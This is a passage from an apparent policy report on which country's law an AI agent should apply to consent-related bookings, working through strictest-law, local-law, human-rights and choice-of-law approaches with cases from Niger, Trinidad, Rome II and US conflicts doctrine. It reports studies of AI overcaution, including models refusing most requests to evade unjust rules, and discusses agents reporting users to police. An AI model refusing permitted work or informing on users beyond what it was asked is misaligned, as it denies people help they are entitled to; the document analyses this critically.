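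Niger's new penal code punishes same-sex acts with five to ten years in prison and a fine. According to Washington Blade's *Niger recriminalizes homosexuality* (2026), the same penalty applies to anyone who officiates at, witnesses or organises a same-sex wedding. An agent that books a registrar and a room for two men marrying in Amsterdam is helping to organise such a wedding. Niger's law has no real link to that booking, so refusing it would not prevent a breach of any applicable law. A rule that the agent must follow the strictest law anywhere in the world would still require it to refuse, which would let Niger's military government decide whether the agent can help with a Dutch wedding, although the couple have no say in how Niger is governed.

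The veto is also much easier to create than to remove. A new ban in one country restricts the agent everywhere, and the restriction lasts until no country has such a ban. On 10 November 2026 the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, Trinidad and Tobago's final court of appeal, struck down that country's ban. JCPC's *The Attorney General of Trinidad and Tobago and others v Jason Jones* (2026) lists the questions in the case, including whether the offences were "reasonably justifiable" in a society that respects individual rights. The judges unanimously held that they were not, because the right to private life protects sexual activity in private "between consenting adults". Under the worldwide version, the ruling would not have changed an agent's behaviour, even in Trinidad.

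ETV Bharat's *Top UK Appeals Court Rules Gay Sex Not A Crime* (2026) notes that Trinidad had not enforced its ban in recent history. An agent applying the strictest law worldwide would have enforced that ban against couples in Manchester while the police in Port of Spain ignored it. Kolt and colleagues raise the general problem that legislators write most laws expecting only partial enforcement, so perfect compliance by AI systems could be socially undesirable even where technically possible. Combining every country's unenforced laws would make this problem much worse.

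### When refusing is also unlawful

An agent that follows the strictest law can be sure of breaking no law only if doing nothing is always lawful. Britain's Equality Act 2010 generally forbids businesses that serve the public from refusing customers because of their sexual orientation. In Bull v Hall (2013), decided under earlier regulations with a similar ban, the Supreme Court held that hotel owners had discriminated unlawfully by refusing a double room to two men in a civil partnership. If an agent refused to book such a room in Manchester because other countries criminalise gay sex, its deployer could face a similar claim. When refusing must also be lawful, the agent may have no option that complies with both British law and the law of Niger, which forbids the booking.

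Such conflicts are rarer under the linked version, but they exist. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions against Cuba and Iran. A company subject to both laws may be unable to obey both, and the strictest-law rule gives no way to choose which to break.

### The criticism of uniform refusals

Chatbot developers faced a related problem in training one model for users everywhere. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) criticised the "one-size-fits-all" approach, in which a model refuses whatever its provider considers unsafe. They argued that social norms differ between regions, for example on alcohol, and that some users, such as video game writers, need material that a general-purpose model refuses.

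Their alternative was to train a model to follow a "safety config", a written description of what a particular service allows. In one config, an imagined publisher serving Arab and Islamic regions did not allow alcoholic drinks in its books. When the researchers asked for a story about someone who opens a bar, the model wrote about a woman who serves juice, coffee and tea. The provider reviews each config and ordinary users cannot write their own, which partly answers the worry about shopping for lenient rules.

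The researchers rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 1, then multiplied the rating by 1 if the answer obeyed the config and by −1 if it did not. A refusal scores zero, which is better than a helpful answer that breaks the rules and worse than a helpful answer that obeys them. A model that always refuses therefore never gets a negative score, but its total is zero. The strictest-law rule has no comparable way to count the help that people lose.

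Most later research has also favoured adapting AI systems to their context. *Whose Truth?* (2025) proposes that an AI system's answers should fit what is appropriate in each place, and treats legal drinking ages as one of the easier cases. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes safety as varying with culture, jurisdiction and organisational policy, and makes the training reward adjustable to match.

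Uniform standards can also be too lenient. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, found that raters' cultural region helped explain their safety ratings in six datasets, even after allowing for demographics such as age, gender and ethnicity. They estimated that about 10 per cent of the items they examined were likely to pass as safe unless raters from enough cultures reviewed them. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a dataset of more than 1,000 safety rules, draws most of its source policies from Western institutions and global platforms.

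Defenders of the strictest-law rule can therefore say that the 2024 criticism was aimed at developers who applied one standard of their own everywhere, not at a rule that allows only what every country permits. But the complaint that such a model is too restrictive applies with more force to a worldwide strictest-law rule, under which the agent would have to refuse the wine in Lisbon as well.

### Narrower versions

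The easiest reply to these objections is to give up the worldwide version. The linked version lets the agent book the wedding in Amsterdam, and it is close to a cautious lawyer's advice to obey every law that applies. But the agent again needs to know where people are, and the dispute becomes which links count. If the location of the deployer's servers were enough, the American federal ban on cannabis would stop an agent on American servers from ordering it for anybody in Toronto.

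Another reply keeps the worldwide version but limits it to grave, irreversible harm, such as death, permanent injury or the publication of an intimate image that nobody can fully withdraw. The rule would then no longer cover the wine or the wedding, and it would fit the argument about mistakes. But governments disagree about harm as well as consent, and some of those that ban gay sex regard it as a grave harm to society. A developer would therefore have to count only harm to identifiable people, which is roughly Mill's position. That seems reasonable, but the rule would no longer be neutral between legal systems.

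Defenders can also point out that a user can still open a browser and make the booking after an agent refuses, so the refusal is not a ban. This is a good answer for most people now, but it will weaken if shops and clinics come to deal mainly with agents. It is already a poor answer for someone whose illness prevents her from using a keyboard.

### The three test cases

The worldwide version forbids the agent to order cannabis for the Singaporean in Toronto, and would forbid it even if he were Canadian. Under the linked version, the answer depends on how broadly the agent defines the act. Singapore's law on drug use abroad covers smoking the cannabis, not ordering it, so an agent that considers only the order could go ahead. An agent that also considers what the order is for must refuse him, but could serve a Canadian friend who makes the same request. The broader definition seems more sensible,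 since people rarely order cannabis just to own it, but it makes the service depend on the customer's nationality.

The linked and worldwide versions both forbid booking the tongue splitting in Manchester, because English law applies to it and does not accept the customer's consent. If the customer then asks for a studio in Berlin, the linked version would have the agent consider mainly German law, which probably accepts the consent but may require the practitioner to hold a medical licence. The worldwide version would still forbid the booking because of English law, and so would the version limited to grave, irreversible harm. The limited version is most persuasive here, since the injury is lasting and a wrongful refusal would do the customer little harm.

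The worldwide version would stop the agent from helping the woman in Bristol with her Swiss application, or a woman in Zurich with hers. The linked version would probably also stop it from helping the woman in Bristol, although it is unsettled whether English law applies to an American deployer. An agent that treats a ban as binding whenever it might apply would refuse, while one that counts only established law might proceed.

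Limiting the rule to irreversible harm does not settle her case, because delay could also do irreversible harm if she becomes too ill to travel. If the agent refuses to fill in the form, a relative may well do it, and would then bear the legal risk instead of the company.

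## Should an agent apply the law of the place where its user is?

Under a local-law rule, an agent applies the law of the place where its user is. Of the two poker players who want seats in Saturday's tournament, it would book a seat for the one in London, where this is an ordinary purchase, and refuse the one in Tokyo, where playing is a crime. An agent that followed the strictest law in the world would have to refuse both.

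### The case for local law

People have to obey the law of the place they are in, whether or not they use an agent. They can usually foresee this; a Portuguese traveller in Riyadh expects Saudi law to apply. Many of them also had a vote on that law. In arguing for law-following AI, O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law to a developer's own ethics largely because elected legislatures make it, and they claim this advantage only for a republic. Their argument fits the law of the user's own community best, because a voter in Amsterdam has some say over Dutch law but none over Niger's.

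The rule also applies each country's bans only in that country. When the Privy Council struck down Trinidad and Tobago's ban on gay sex, an agent following local law could have changed its behaviour there the same day, without waiting for the other 65 countries with such bans to lift theirs.

Online services already work this way. Betting apps check where their customers are, and X geoblocked the stabbing video in Australia. In January 2026, after people had used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised pictures of women and children, xAI announced that Grok would stop editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing in places where the law forbids it (Kurtenbach, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, 2026). But according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), the company also said that its block on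 such edits by the Grok account applied to all users on X, so it evidently did not want to rely on local law alone.

### Four meanings of "local"

The rule normally refers to the user's location when she makes the request. It could also refer to her habitual residence, the country where her life is centred, which a two-week holiday abroad does not change. Some laws depend on nationality instead, and others on the place where the act takes effect. All four lead to Portuguese law for a Portuguese woman ordering wine at home in Lisbon, but they do not all lead to the same law in the three test cases.

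| Meaning of "local" | Cannabis in Toronto | Tongue splitting in Manchester | Swiss application from Bristol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present location | Canada: lawful | Germany: consent probably valid | England: help is an offence |
| Habitual residence | Canada or Singapore, depending on how settled he is | Germany, if the customer lives there | England: help is an offence |
| Nationality | Singapore: smoking is an offence | Germany, if the customer is German | The United Kingdom, if she is British, which does not settle whether English or Scots law applies |
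| Where the act takes effect | Canada: lawful | England: consent invalid | Switzerland for the death: help is lawful if unselfish |

For the cannabis order, the agent needs two of these facts. The man's present location determines whether the shop may sell to him, and his nationality determines whether he risks prosecution when he flies home. For the tongue splitting, the agent needs the place where the act takes effect, wherever the customer was when booking. For the woman in Bristol, present location and residence both lead to English law. They are the right facts for judging the help she wants because she needs it in Bristol, even though the death would be in Switzerland.

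Nationality is the least useful of the four as a general test. It does not determine whether English or Scottish law applies to a British user, or whether Oregon or Idaho law applies to an American. It would also apply Indian gambling law to an Indian engineer who has lived in Berlin for thirty years.

Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which jurisdiction counts. They suggest that an AI system could identify the jurisdiction from live location data, information about the user or deployer, and legal agreements. Those sources would help establish present location and residence. The agent has to look at the act itself to find out where it takes effect, for example by reading the studio's address.

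### When the affected person is somewhere else

If a user asks for something that affects another person, the user's law may not protect that person. England has an offence of creating a realistic intimate fake of an adult, but Scotland does not. A man in Dumfries, Scotland, could ask an agent for such a picture of a woman in Carlisle, England, and an agent that checked only for a creation offence where he was would find none. The woman would then be subject to Scots law without having agreed to it or having a vote in Scotland.

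Applying the user's law can also deny the affected person a choice allowed where they live. Suppose a daughter in Bristol asks an agent to arrange an assisted-dying assessment for her mother, who lives in Utrecht. Dutch law lets the mother ask for one, but English law may treat the daughter's help as a crime.

For intimate images, an agent should require the depicted person's consent everywhere. A user loses little if an agent refuses to make a fake nude of someone who has not agreed to it, and hardly any legislature has set out to guarantee the freedom to make one. The agent could instead apply the affected person's law whenever that person is not the user. This would protect the woman in Carlisle only if the agent knew where she was, which a photograph rarely shows, and it would not protect a woman who lives in Dumfries.

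Some American officials have asked for a control of this kind. The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit Images Generated By Grok* records a coalition's demand that X let its users decide whether Grok may edit their content. This setting would work wherever the person asking Grok for an edit was, but it would not help people whose pictures someone else had posted.

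### Travel and disguised locations

Users can also choose a lenient law by going somewhere else, often legitimately, like the patient from Idaho who seeks an assessment in Portland. A supporter of the local-law rule can accept this, since people who travel have always come under different laws. But it is unfair that only people with the money and health to travel can choose their law this way.

Using a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in London while staying in Tokyo is different. The usual defence is that a shopkeeper who makes reasonable checks is not to blame for accepting a convincing false identity card. This defence is weaker for an agent, which often knows more than a shopkeeper or a website does. If an agent has read "back in Tokyo on Monday" in its user's calendar, it cannot reasonably treat him as being in London on Tuesday just because his connection seems to come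 from there. How accurately such signals locate people is a technical question, but the agent should at least consider the ones it has.

Agents can also get past other companies' location checks without anyone intending it. Many control a web browser that runs in a data centre, so a poker site may place the user in Virginia when they are in Osaka. An agent that follows local law would therefore have to check its user's location itself, and ideally tell the site.

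### Offences that follow the user

Singapore bans drug use abroad, and South Korea applies its law to its citizens' conduct overseas. An agent that considers only the law of the place where its user is may describe Canadian law correctly and still lead a user from either country towards prosecution at home.

A warning would deal with most of this problem. The agent could tell the man in Toronto that the shop may sell to him but that Singapore may punish him for smoking what he buys. The legal risk is mainly his, and he is an adult who can decide whether to take it. But to give that warning, the agent must look beyond the law of the place where he is and know his citizenship. Demanding a passport from everyone who orders something would be intrusive, so a sensible compromise is to warn users whose nationality the agent already knows and briefly mention the possibility to others who are clearly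 travelling.

### Unjust local law

The reasons for following local law are weakest in an autocracy, because its subjects did not choose the legislature and often cannot foresee how officials will apply a vague offence such as insulting the state. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent that rigorously obeyed such a government could prevent acts of resistance or be used for compulsory surveillance and reporting of dissidents. In their terms, law-following AI promotes the rule of law in a republic but may promote "rule by law" in an autocracy. A local-law rule makes this worry more pressing because it would give every such government obedient agents on its territory, including agents built by companies in democracies.

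Chatbots already refuse many requests to get round bad rules. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested 18 model configurations on 1,290 cases they had written with the help of a language model. A small share were controls with a fair rule. In the rest, the rule came from an illegitimate authority, was unjust or absurd, was unfairly applied, or deserved an exception. A reply counted as helpful only if the user could act on it. The models failed to help with 75.4 per cent of requests to evade the bad rules. In one case, a journalist under authoritarian censorship asked for help, and one model gave advice while another declined.

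In more than half of their refusals, the models discussed what was wrong with the rule before declining. Making them more obliging would not be enough, because Grok 4, which helped people evade bad rules most often, in 58 per cent of cases, also helped them evade a third of the fair ones. The test has limits here, since it covered landlords and employers as well as governments, included only obvious injustices, and measured what chatbots wrote, not what agents did. It still shows that refusal has a downside. A local-law rule without exceptions would require agents to refuse to help the journalist, which would otherwise count as a mistake.

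### A human-rights floor

An agent could follow local law unless that law violates a basic human right. Kolt and colleagues think a well-aligned AI system clearly must not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax law that mainly harms a minority with no political power. They also warn that AI systems that choose which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of law. One response they suggest is to align AI systems with the universal human rights in international law.

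Such a floor would settle some disputes about consent. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main United Nations treaty on those rights, protects private life, and more than 170 states have joined it. In Toonen v Australia (1994), the committee that monitors the treaty found that Tasmania's ban on sex between consenting men violated this protection. Niger joined the treaty in 1986, so an agent that disregarded Niger's new ban would be relying on a commitment Niger had made.

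But the floor would be low, and none of the three test cases would fall below it. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the convictions in *Brown* and Hungary's ban on assisted dying, and no major human-rights body has recognised a general right to gamble or smoke cannabis. A low floor is an advantage if the aim is to prevent agents from serving repression, because it would leave most disagreements about consent to each country.

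Someone would have to decide where the floor lies. Existing bodies cannot fully settle this, because their decisions cover few laws and sometimes conflict. The European Court of Human Rights upheld France's ban on full-face veils in 2014, but the United Nations Human Rights Committee found in 2018 that the same ban violated the rights of two women, so a developer would have to choose between the two decisions.

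Critics can therefore say that the floor replaces law with the developer's values. O'Keefe and colleagues describe the anger in 2024 when Google's Gemini, which had been trained to produce more diverse pictures, drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. Critics concluded that Google's staff had built their politics into the product. *Governance by Design* (2026), a proposal for organising societies of AI agents across the internet, objects specifically to building in the European Union's fundamental rights. It calls such a design "jurisdictionally parochial" and prefers a common structure whose values can vary by jurisdiction.

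This objection is strong against a regional charter or a list that a company writes for itself. It is weaker against a published rule that the agent will disregard a local ban only where an international body has found such a ban incompatible with a widely accepted treaty. The developer would still have some discretion, but obeying every local law is also the developer's choice, and it harms people like the journalist.

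Governments may respond by blocking the agent, as some did with Grok for very different reasons. A developer with staff in the country may also have to choose between maintaining the floor and protecting those staff. It may then be more honest to withdraw a function than to offer it and enforce the ban.

### Refusing, reporting and enforcing

In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues define law-following to cover only refusal. Under this definition, an agent need not report a user who asks for something illegal, or enforce the law by cancelling her bookings or freezing her money.

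Reporting the user can harm her much more than refusing to help. If an agent declines to complete the Swiss application, the woman in Bristol loses only time. If it sends her messages to the police, they may investigate the daughter who offered to help. The agent would harm the person whose consent was in question, and people in her position would stop telling it the truth. Human helpers rarely have a duty to report. In England, merely failing to report a serious offence has generally not been a crime since 1967, with exceptions such as terrorism.

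Reporting a user is easier to defend when someone else has not consented than when an adult places an illegal bet, which has no comparable victim. The attorneys general also wanted X to act against users who had generated illegal content with Grok, including by reporting them to the authorities. Those users had made images of people who never agreed, some of them children, and a report may be the only way to protect the people depicted.

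The local-law rule is most dangerous when the local law requires reporting, because an agent's operator then breaks the law by staying silent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on a system of agent identity in China, proposes that a state with a strong rule of law must not honour requests to trace agents if they come from a state without it, unless that state offers equivalent due process. The paper predicts that the agent economy will split between these two groups of states. Developers could apply the same test to demands for users' data, and avoid storing data they could not protect.

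### The developer's law or a declared law

An agent could instead follow its developer's home law everywhere. The developer knows this law best and faces the most legal risk from it. But an American developer would still have to choose which state's law to apply to assisted dying. A Chinese developer's agent might refuse to have the kind of sexual conversation that led to the Alien Chat convictions with a German adult, who has no say over Chinese law.

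Some of this may already happen without anyone choosing it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) describes experiments that varied only the political features of a request to test whether language models reproduce authoritarian censorship. The resulting differences appeared even in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The paper argues that the limits a state induces can therefore reappear wherever a model runs, even though the state has no power over foreign users. It acknowledges that comparing models from different countries cannot prove that regulation caused the differences, because the models' training data and design also differ.

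The other alternative is to let the user or the deployer declare a legal system, much as companies name a governing law in their contracts. A hospital in Melbourne could sensibly set its agent to the law of Victoria. But a private declaration can't change which criminal law applies, and a user in Tokyo could get around Japanese law by declaring English law as easily as by using a VPN. A declaration works better when it can only add restrictions. The Singaporean in Toronto might ask his agent to observe Singapore's drug law so that he doesn't risk prosecution when he flies home, and a recovering gambler might choose the law of Utah because it bans gambling.

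### The three test cases

In its simplest form, the local-law rule depends only on where the user is at the time of the request. It would let the agent book the tongue splitting because the customer is in Berlin. That result is wrong, because every reason for following local law supports English law here. The customer will be in Manchester when the practitioner cuts, the practitioner works there, anyone can foresee that English law applies to an English studio, and the people who can vote to change that law live in Britain. The rule therefore needs to refer to the place where the act will happen.

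The rule lets the agent order the cannabis in Toronto, which is the right result for the shop. The argument from voting supports the rule less well here, because the man can normally vote in Singapore and not in Canada. If the agent orders without warning him, it also fails to make the legal consequences foreseeable, since he may not know that Singapore's law applies to him abroad.

Under the rule, the agent should not complete and submit the application for the woman in Bristol. This fits the reasons for the rule fairly well, because she lives under English law, can find out what it forbids, and could help to elect the members of parliament, who voted on the question in September 2026. But if she flew to Zurich and made the same request from a hotel, the agent could help her, even though her illness and her wishes would be the same. A woman too ill to fly would get no help. If the agent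 instead applied the law of the user's habitual residence, it would refuse her in both places, although Swiss law does not require her to live in Switzerland.

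## Can choice-of-law rules pick one law for the agent?

Whether an agent may help the woman from Bristol once she is in Zurich depends on whether it goes by where she is or where she lives. When a private dispute has links to several countries, judges must choose between facts like these, using choice-of-law rules, also called private international law. According to *Private International Law and Artificial Intelligence*, an article on European law, these rules determine which country's law applies to cross-border private relationships, such as contracts and torts. A tort is a civil wrong, such as an assault or a careless operation, for which the victim can claim compensation.

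Choice-of-law rules usually lead to one country's law for each claim, whereas the strictest-law rule combines several countries' limits. Choice-of-law rules are also more precise than an instruction to follow "local" law, because legislators and judges have had to specify which fact counts in each kind of dispute.

### How a judge chooses a law

Suppose the customer from Berlin goes ahead with the tongue splitting in Manchester, the wound becomes infected, and the customer sues the practitioner for compensation.

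The judge first classifies the claim, because torts and contracts have different choice-of-law rules. The customer might argue that the cutting was a tort, or that the practitioner broke their contract by doing it badly. The judge then looks for the connecting factor, the fact that ties the claim to one country. For most torts in Europe, this is the place of the damage. The practitioner cut the tongue in England, so English law governs the tort claim.

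Before applying that law, the judge checks for overriding mandatory rules, which a court applies whatever law otherwise governs the case. The judge also considers the public-policy exception, which lets a court refuse a foreign rule that offends the basic values of its own legal system. A judge might use it to refuse a foreign rule that treated a young child's consent to such a procedure as valid.

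### A consensual injury under Rome II

In every European Union country except Denmark, the choice-of-law rules for torts come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II. Britain kept the Regulation when it left the Union, so courts in Manchester and Berlin would start from nearly the same text. *Chapter V Common Rules* on the British legislation website reproduces the Regulation's articles on defences and related matters.

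Under the general rule in Article 4, the law of the country where the damage occurs applies, wherever the defendant acted and wherever the indirect consequences appear. For a personal injury, that is the country where the person suffered the injury, so it does not matter that the infection kept the customer off work in Berlin. Rome II also treats England and Scotland as separate countries for this purpose, which avoids the problem that British nationality does not identify one legal system.

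There are two exceptions. If the injured person and the person who may be liable both habitually live in the same country, that country's law applies. German law would govern the claim if the practitioner also lived in Berlin and was visiting Manchester for a tattoo convention. A judge may also apply the law of another country if the tort is "manifestly more closely connected" with it, for example because of an earlier contract between the parties. German law might govern a claim about a session in Manchester if that session was part of a series of procedures that began in Berlin under a German contract.

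The practitioner cannot avoid English law by putting a German-law clause in the consent form. Article 14 lets people choose the law for a tort after the event, but a choice made beforehand is valid only if all the parties are pursuing a commercial activity and have negotiated it freely. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports that people seldom use this freedom. It adds that in countries where courts apply foreign law only if asked, the parties can in effect choose the court's own law by saying nothing.

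Under article 15, the law that governs the claim also covers the "grounds for exemption from liability", which would normally include consent. English law would therefore determine whether the customer's agreement defeats the claim. The rule in *Brown* concerns crimes, so it would not automatically apply. In Murphy v Culhane (1976), a man had pleaded guilty to killing another in a fight. The English Court of Appeal said that the dead man's widow might still lose her civil claim if her husband had helped to start the fight and accepted its risks. A practitioner could likewise be guilty of a crime against a willing customer and still have a defence to the customer's claim for damages.

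The later articles matter most when the governing law is not the law of the place of injury, as when one Berliner injures another, with consent, in Manchester. German law governs their dispute and probably accepts the consent. Article 16 still lets a court apply its own country's overriding mandatory rules, so an English judge could consider whether the English limit on consent is one of them, though this seems to be untested. A German judge could not treat the English limit as mandatory. According to the European Commission, the article covers only the mandatory rules of the court's own country, and legislators deleted a proposal that would have allowed other countries' rules in limited circumstances.

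Under article 17, however, either judge would have to take account of English rules on safety and conduct, "as a matter of fact" and as far as appropriate, when assessing what the practitioner did. A German judge could use English hygiene rules as evidence of how careful the practitioner should have been without applying English law to the claim. Article 26 limits the public-policy exception to results that are manifestly incompatible with the court's own public policy, so a mere difference of opinion about tongue splitting would not be enough.

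Rome II excludes violations of privacy and personality rights, one of the areas where consent matters most, so a claim over a fake intimate image may fall under each country's own choice-of-law rules. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2025) explains that legislators could not agree on a connecting factor because countries balance privacy and free expression differently. It finds that people have trouble predicting which law will apply, and that claimants often sue wherever the law suits them best. The exclusion remains, although the European Parliament proposed in 2012 to apply the law of the country where the most significant part of the damage occurred, unless the defendant could not have foreseen substantial consequences there.

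### Interests and contacts in the United States

American courts once applied the law of the place of injury almost automatically. Brainerd Currie, an American law professor writing in the 1950s and 1960s, thought courts should instead ask what each state's rule was for. A state has an interest in applying its rule only if doing so would serve the rule's purpose. If only one state has such an interest, there is a "false conflict", and the court should apply that state's law.

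The New York Court of Appeals used similar reasoning in Babcock v Jackson (1963). A New York driver had crashed in Ontario and injured his passenger, who was also from New York. Ontario law barred passengers from suing their drivers, mainly to stop drivers and passengers from colluding to defraud insurers. The court applied New York law because New York's policy was to compensate injured passengers, and Ontario had little reason to protect a New York driver and his insurer from fraud.

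The court added that Ontario would usually have the main interest if the issue were how carefully the man had driven. American courts have since developed this into a distinction between rules that regulate conduct and rules that allocate a loss after it has happened. They usually prefer the law of the place where the defendant acted and caused the injury when the issue is conduct, but give more weight to where the parties live when it is loss allocation. A limit on consent to tongue splitting restricts what practitioners may do, so it seems to regulate conduct. An American court that followed this distinction might therefore apply the English limit even to the two Berliners, whose dispute Rome II would place under German law.

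When two states both have a real interest in a case, Currie wanted the court to apply its own state's law, because he thought judges had no authority to weigh one government's policies against another's. Under the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, which the American Law Institute published in 1971, judges consider those policies along with other factors. Section 145 selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the tort and the parties. To identify that state, judges look at where the injury and the conduct occurred, where the parties live and do business, and where their relationship is centred. They assess these contacts in light of the principles in section 6, which include the interested states' policies, the parties' justified expectations, certainty, and the needs of the interstate and international systems.

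About half the American states follow the Restatement for torts. It can handle unusual facts well, but it gives the considerations in section 6 no fixed order, and two reasonable judges can apply them to the same case and choose different laws. A developer who put section 6 into an agent's instructions would leave nearly all of the decision to the model.

### The Austrian gambler and the Maltese directors

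In January 2026 the EU's highest court applied Rome II to an online activity that one country licensed and another prohibited. A man living in Austria had lost almost €20,000 to an online casino run by Titanium Brace Marketing, which had a gambling licence in Malta but none in Austria. The company was in liquidation, so he sued its two directors in Austria, arguing that Austrian law made them personally liable for the illegal games. The directors answered that Maltese law applied and did not make a company's officers liable to its creditors.

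The ruling, known as *Wunner*, favoured the gambler on the choice of law. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Online games of chance* (2026), the damage occurred where the player habitually lives. The Austrian prohibition protected the gambler's interests, and he had played from Austria. The Court also thought online games have no obvious physical location, so it treated them as taking place where the player lives. An Austrian court may still apply another country's law if the tort is manifestly more closely connected with that country.

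The Court first had to decide whether Rome II covered the claim, because the regulation excludes the liability of company officers under company law. Cassar Pullicino and Refalo (2026), two lawyers at a Maltese firm, explain that national choice-of-law rules would have applied if the claim had fallen under this exclusion. The Court held that the exclusion concerns how a company is organised and run, and that a duty not to offer illegal gambling to the public is not part of a company's internal affairs.

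EAPIL's *CJEU* (2026), a comment from the European Association of Private International Law, points out that a literal reading of the ruling has an odd result. An Austrian on holiday in Malta may lawfully gamble in a casino there, but if he plays the same games on his phone in Malta, the damage would count as occurring in Austria. *CJEU* suggests that the ruling may be narrower, since an adviser to the Court had relied on the player's long relationship with the casino. A narrower reading would be better, as the example of the player from Tokyo shows. If he played online during a holiday in London, his habitual residence would lead to Japanese law applying, although Japan's gambling offence does not cover what he does abroad.

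In reply to the same comment, Geert van Calster, a specialist in the field, argued that *Wunner* makes too much depend on how a claimant formulates the claim. His criticism matters for disputes about consent because the Court's reasoning favours whichever country has a ban. The Court described the damage as an interference with interests that Austria's prohibition protects, so it relied on Austrian law to find the damage that made Austrian law apply. A claimant from a permissive country would have no similar interest to point to.

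Eunews (2026) reported in April that the Court had again ruled for gamblers, allowing players to reclaim their stakes from operators in other member states if the games were illegal where the players lived. But choosing a law does not guarantee payment. In 2023 Malta told its courts not to enforce foreign judgments against its licensed gambling companies over services that Maltese law permits.

### Where AI fits in

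The European Union has no choice-of-law rules specifically for AI, though the European Parliament once proposed some. According to von Hein, one rule in the Parliament's draft defined the territorial reach of strict liability for high-risk systems, and another covered fault liability for lower-risk ones. A later proposal on AI liability contained no choice-of-law rules, and the Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). Fossati finds in *AI Systems and Product Liability in the EU* that the Union's AI legislation seems to neglect private international law completely.

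Scholars disagree about how much this matters. Cappiello (2026), in *Converging substantive and choice-of-law rules in AI-related harm*, thinks the existing rules may need to be reconsidered. The European Commission considers it too early to add special rules, since courts have had few cases and legal systems have not yet decided whether the producer or the user of an AI system should be mainly liable. Svantesson expects "new twists, but same old issues". His example is an Italian company that trains a model on servers in the United States and Singapore with staff in India and Nigeria. Treating the training as if it happened in one place would be a legal fiction, but lawyers have used the same fiction for online defamation for years.

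Kolt and colleagues propose that developers use "established principles of conflict of laws" to determine an AI system's jurisdiction. The table shows how the two main approaches to torts would treat the places on their list.

| Place | Rome II | Restatement (Second), section 145 |
|---|---|---|
| Server | No weight under the general rule | Little weight, unless a court finds that the harmful conduct took place there |
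| Developer | Matters if it shares a home country with the injured person; a fallback in some product claims | Counts as a party's place of business, if the developer is a party |
| Deployer | Matters if it shares a home country with the injured person | Counts as a place of business, and perhaps as the place of the conduct |
| User | Decisive if the user is injured there | Counts as the user's home, and as the place of injury if the user is hurt there |
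| Affected person | Decisive if that is where the injury happens | Usually weighs heavily |

Both approaches favour the place where a person gets hurt over the place where a company keeps its computers. This helps because a developer's servers are easier to move than a patient's clinic.

Kolt and colleagues leave open who should decide which jurisdiction's law applies. For torts in Europe, legislators have written the rule, judges apply it, and the parties can choose the law themselves within the limits of article 14. An agent has to act before any judge is involved, so in practice its developer would have to turn the legislators' rule into instructions. The survey suggests giving the system a regularly updated database of each jurisdiction's law and written rules for choosing between them.

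In contract cases, it is often hard to decide whose act the agent's message was. *5th German Conference for Young Researchers in Private International Law in Heidelberg* (Dintelmann, 2025) summarises a talk by Peter Moser, who argued that an AI agent is not a legal entity, so its declarations must be attributed to someone else. To decide whom, he would apply the law that would govern the contract if it were valid.

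Svantesson prefers a different connecting factor for conduct on the internet, which he calls "market sovereignty". A state would have a justified claim over online conduct if it could effectively shut that conduct out of its market. This fits a deployer that sells subscriptions in Germany and can lose its German customers, but it fits less well when the agent harms someone in a country where the deployer has no business to lose. Svantesson accepts that his approach needs safeguards that do not yet exist, such as a test for balancing the interests involved.

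### Limits of the method

Choice-of-law rules were designed for private claims. Rome II applies only in "civil and commercial matters". A criminal court normally applies only its own country's law, so a finding that German law governs a claim for damages does not protect anyone from an English prosecution. In most of the disputes about consent, the risk to the agent's user or deployer is a criminal charge or a regulator's fine. There may be no private claim at all, for example when a buyer receives the cannabis they ordered and has no reason to sue.

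Even for private claims, courts apply the rules to each claim separately, so one booking can lead to claims under different laws. Suppose the customer with the infected tongue also sued the American developer, arguing that the agent was defective because it had booked an operation with an unqualified person. Article 5 of Rome II has a separate rule for products. The first option is the law of the country where the injured person lives, if the product was on the market there. Here that would be German law, while English law would govern the claim against the practitioner. Lawyers still debate how article 5 applies to AI, which was the subject of another talk in Heidelberg.

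Several of the steps also depend on the law of the country where the case is being heard, including overriding mandatory rules, public policy and Currie's answer to a real conflict. When the agent receives a request, no court is hearing a case, so the agent has no such law to apply. It could predict where a lawsuit would take place, but the outcome might depend heavily on that guess. For the two Berliners, an English, a German and an American judge could each treat the English limit on consent differently.

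### Borrowing the method

Choice-of-law rules are not a complete answer because of these objections, but an agent could still follow similar steps. It would classify the request, find the place with the closest legitimate interest in it, and apply that place's law on consent. Criminal bans would work like overriding mandatory rules, so a permissive law could not displace them.

A similar approach has been proposed for online platforms, which also have to act before a court does. European law defines illegal content by reference to the laws of the Union and its member states, without saying which state's law applies. Dintelmann reports that Loïc Bréhin suggested at the Heidelberg conference that content be judged under the law that would govern the victim's tort claim. The analogy is useful, but unlike a platform, which can usually look at an existing post, an agent has to judge an act that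 has not happened yet.

The weak point is deciding which rules count as mandatory. If the agent treats every criminal ban with some link to the request as mandatory, it ends up applying the linked version of the strictest-law rule, and the earlier steps make no difference. Article 16 avoids this problem for judges by admitting only their own country's mandatory rules, but the agent can't use that limit because it has no country.

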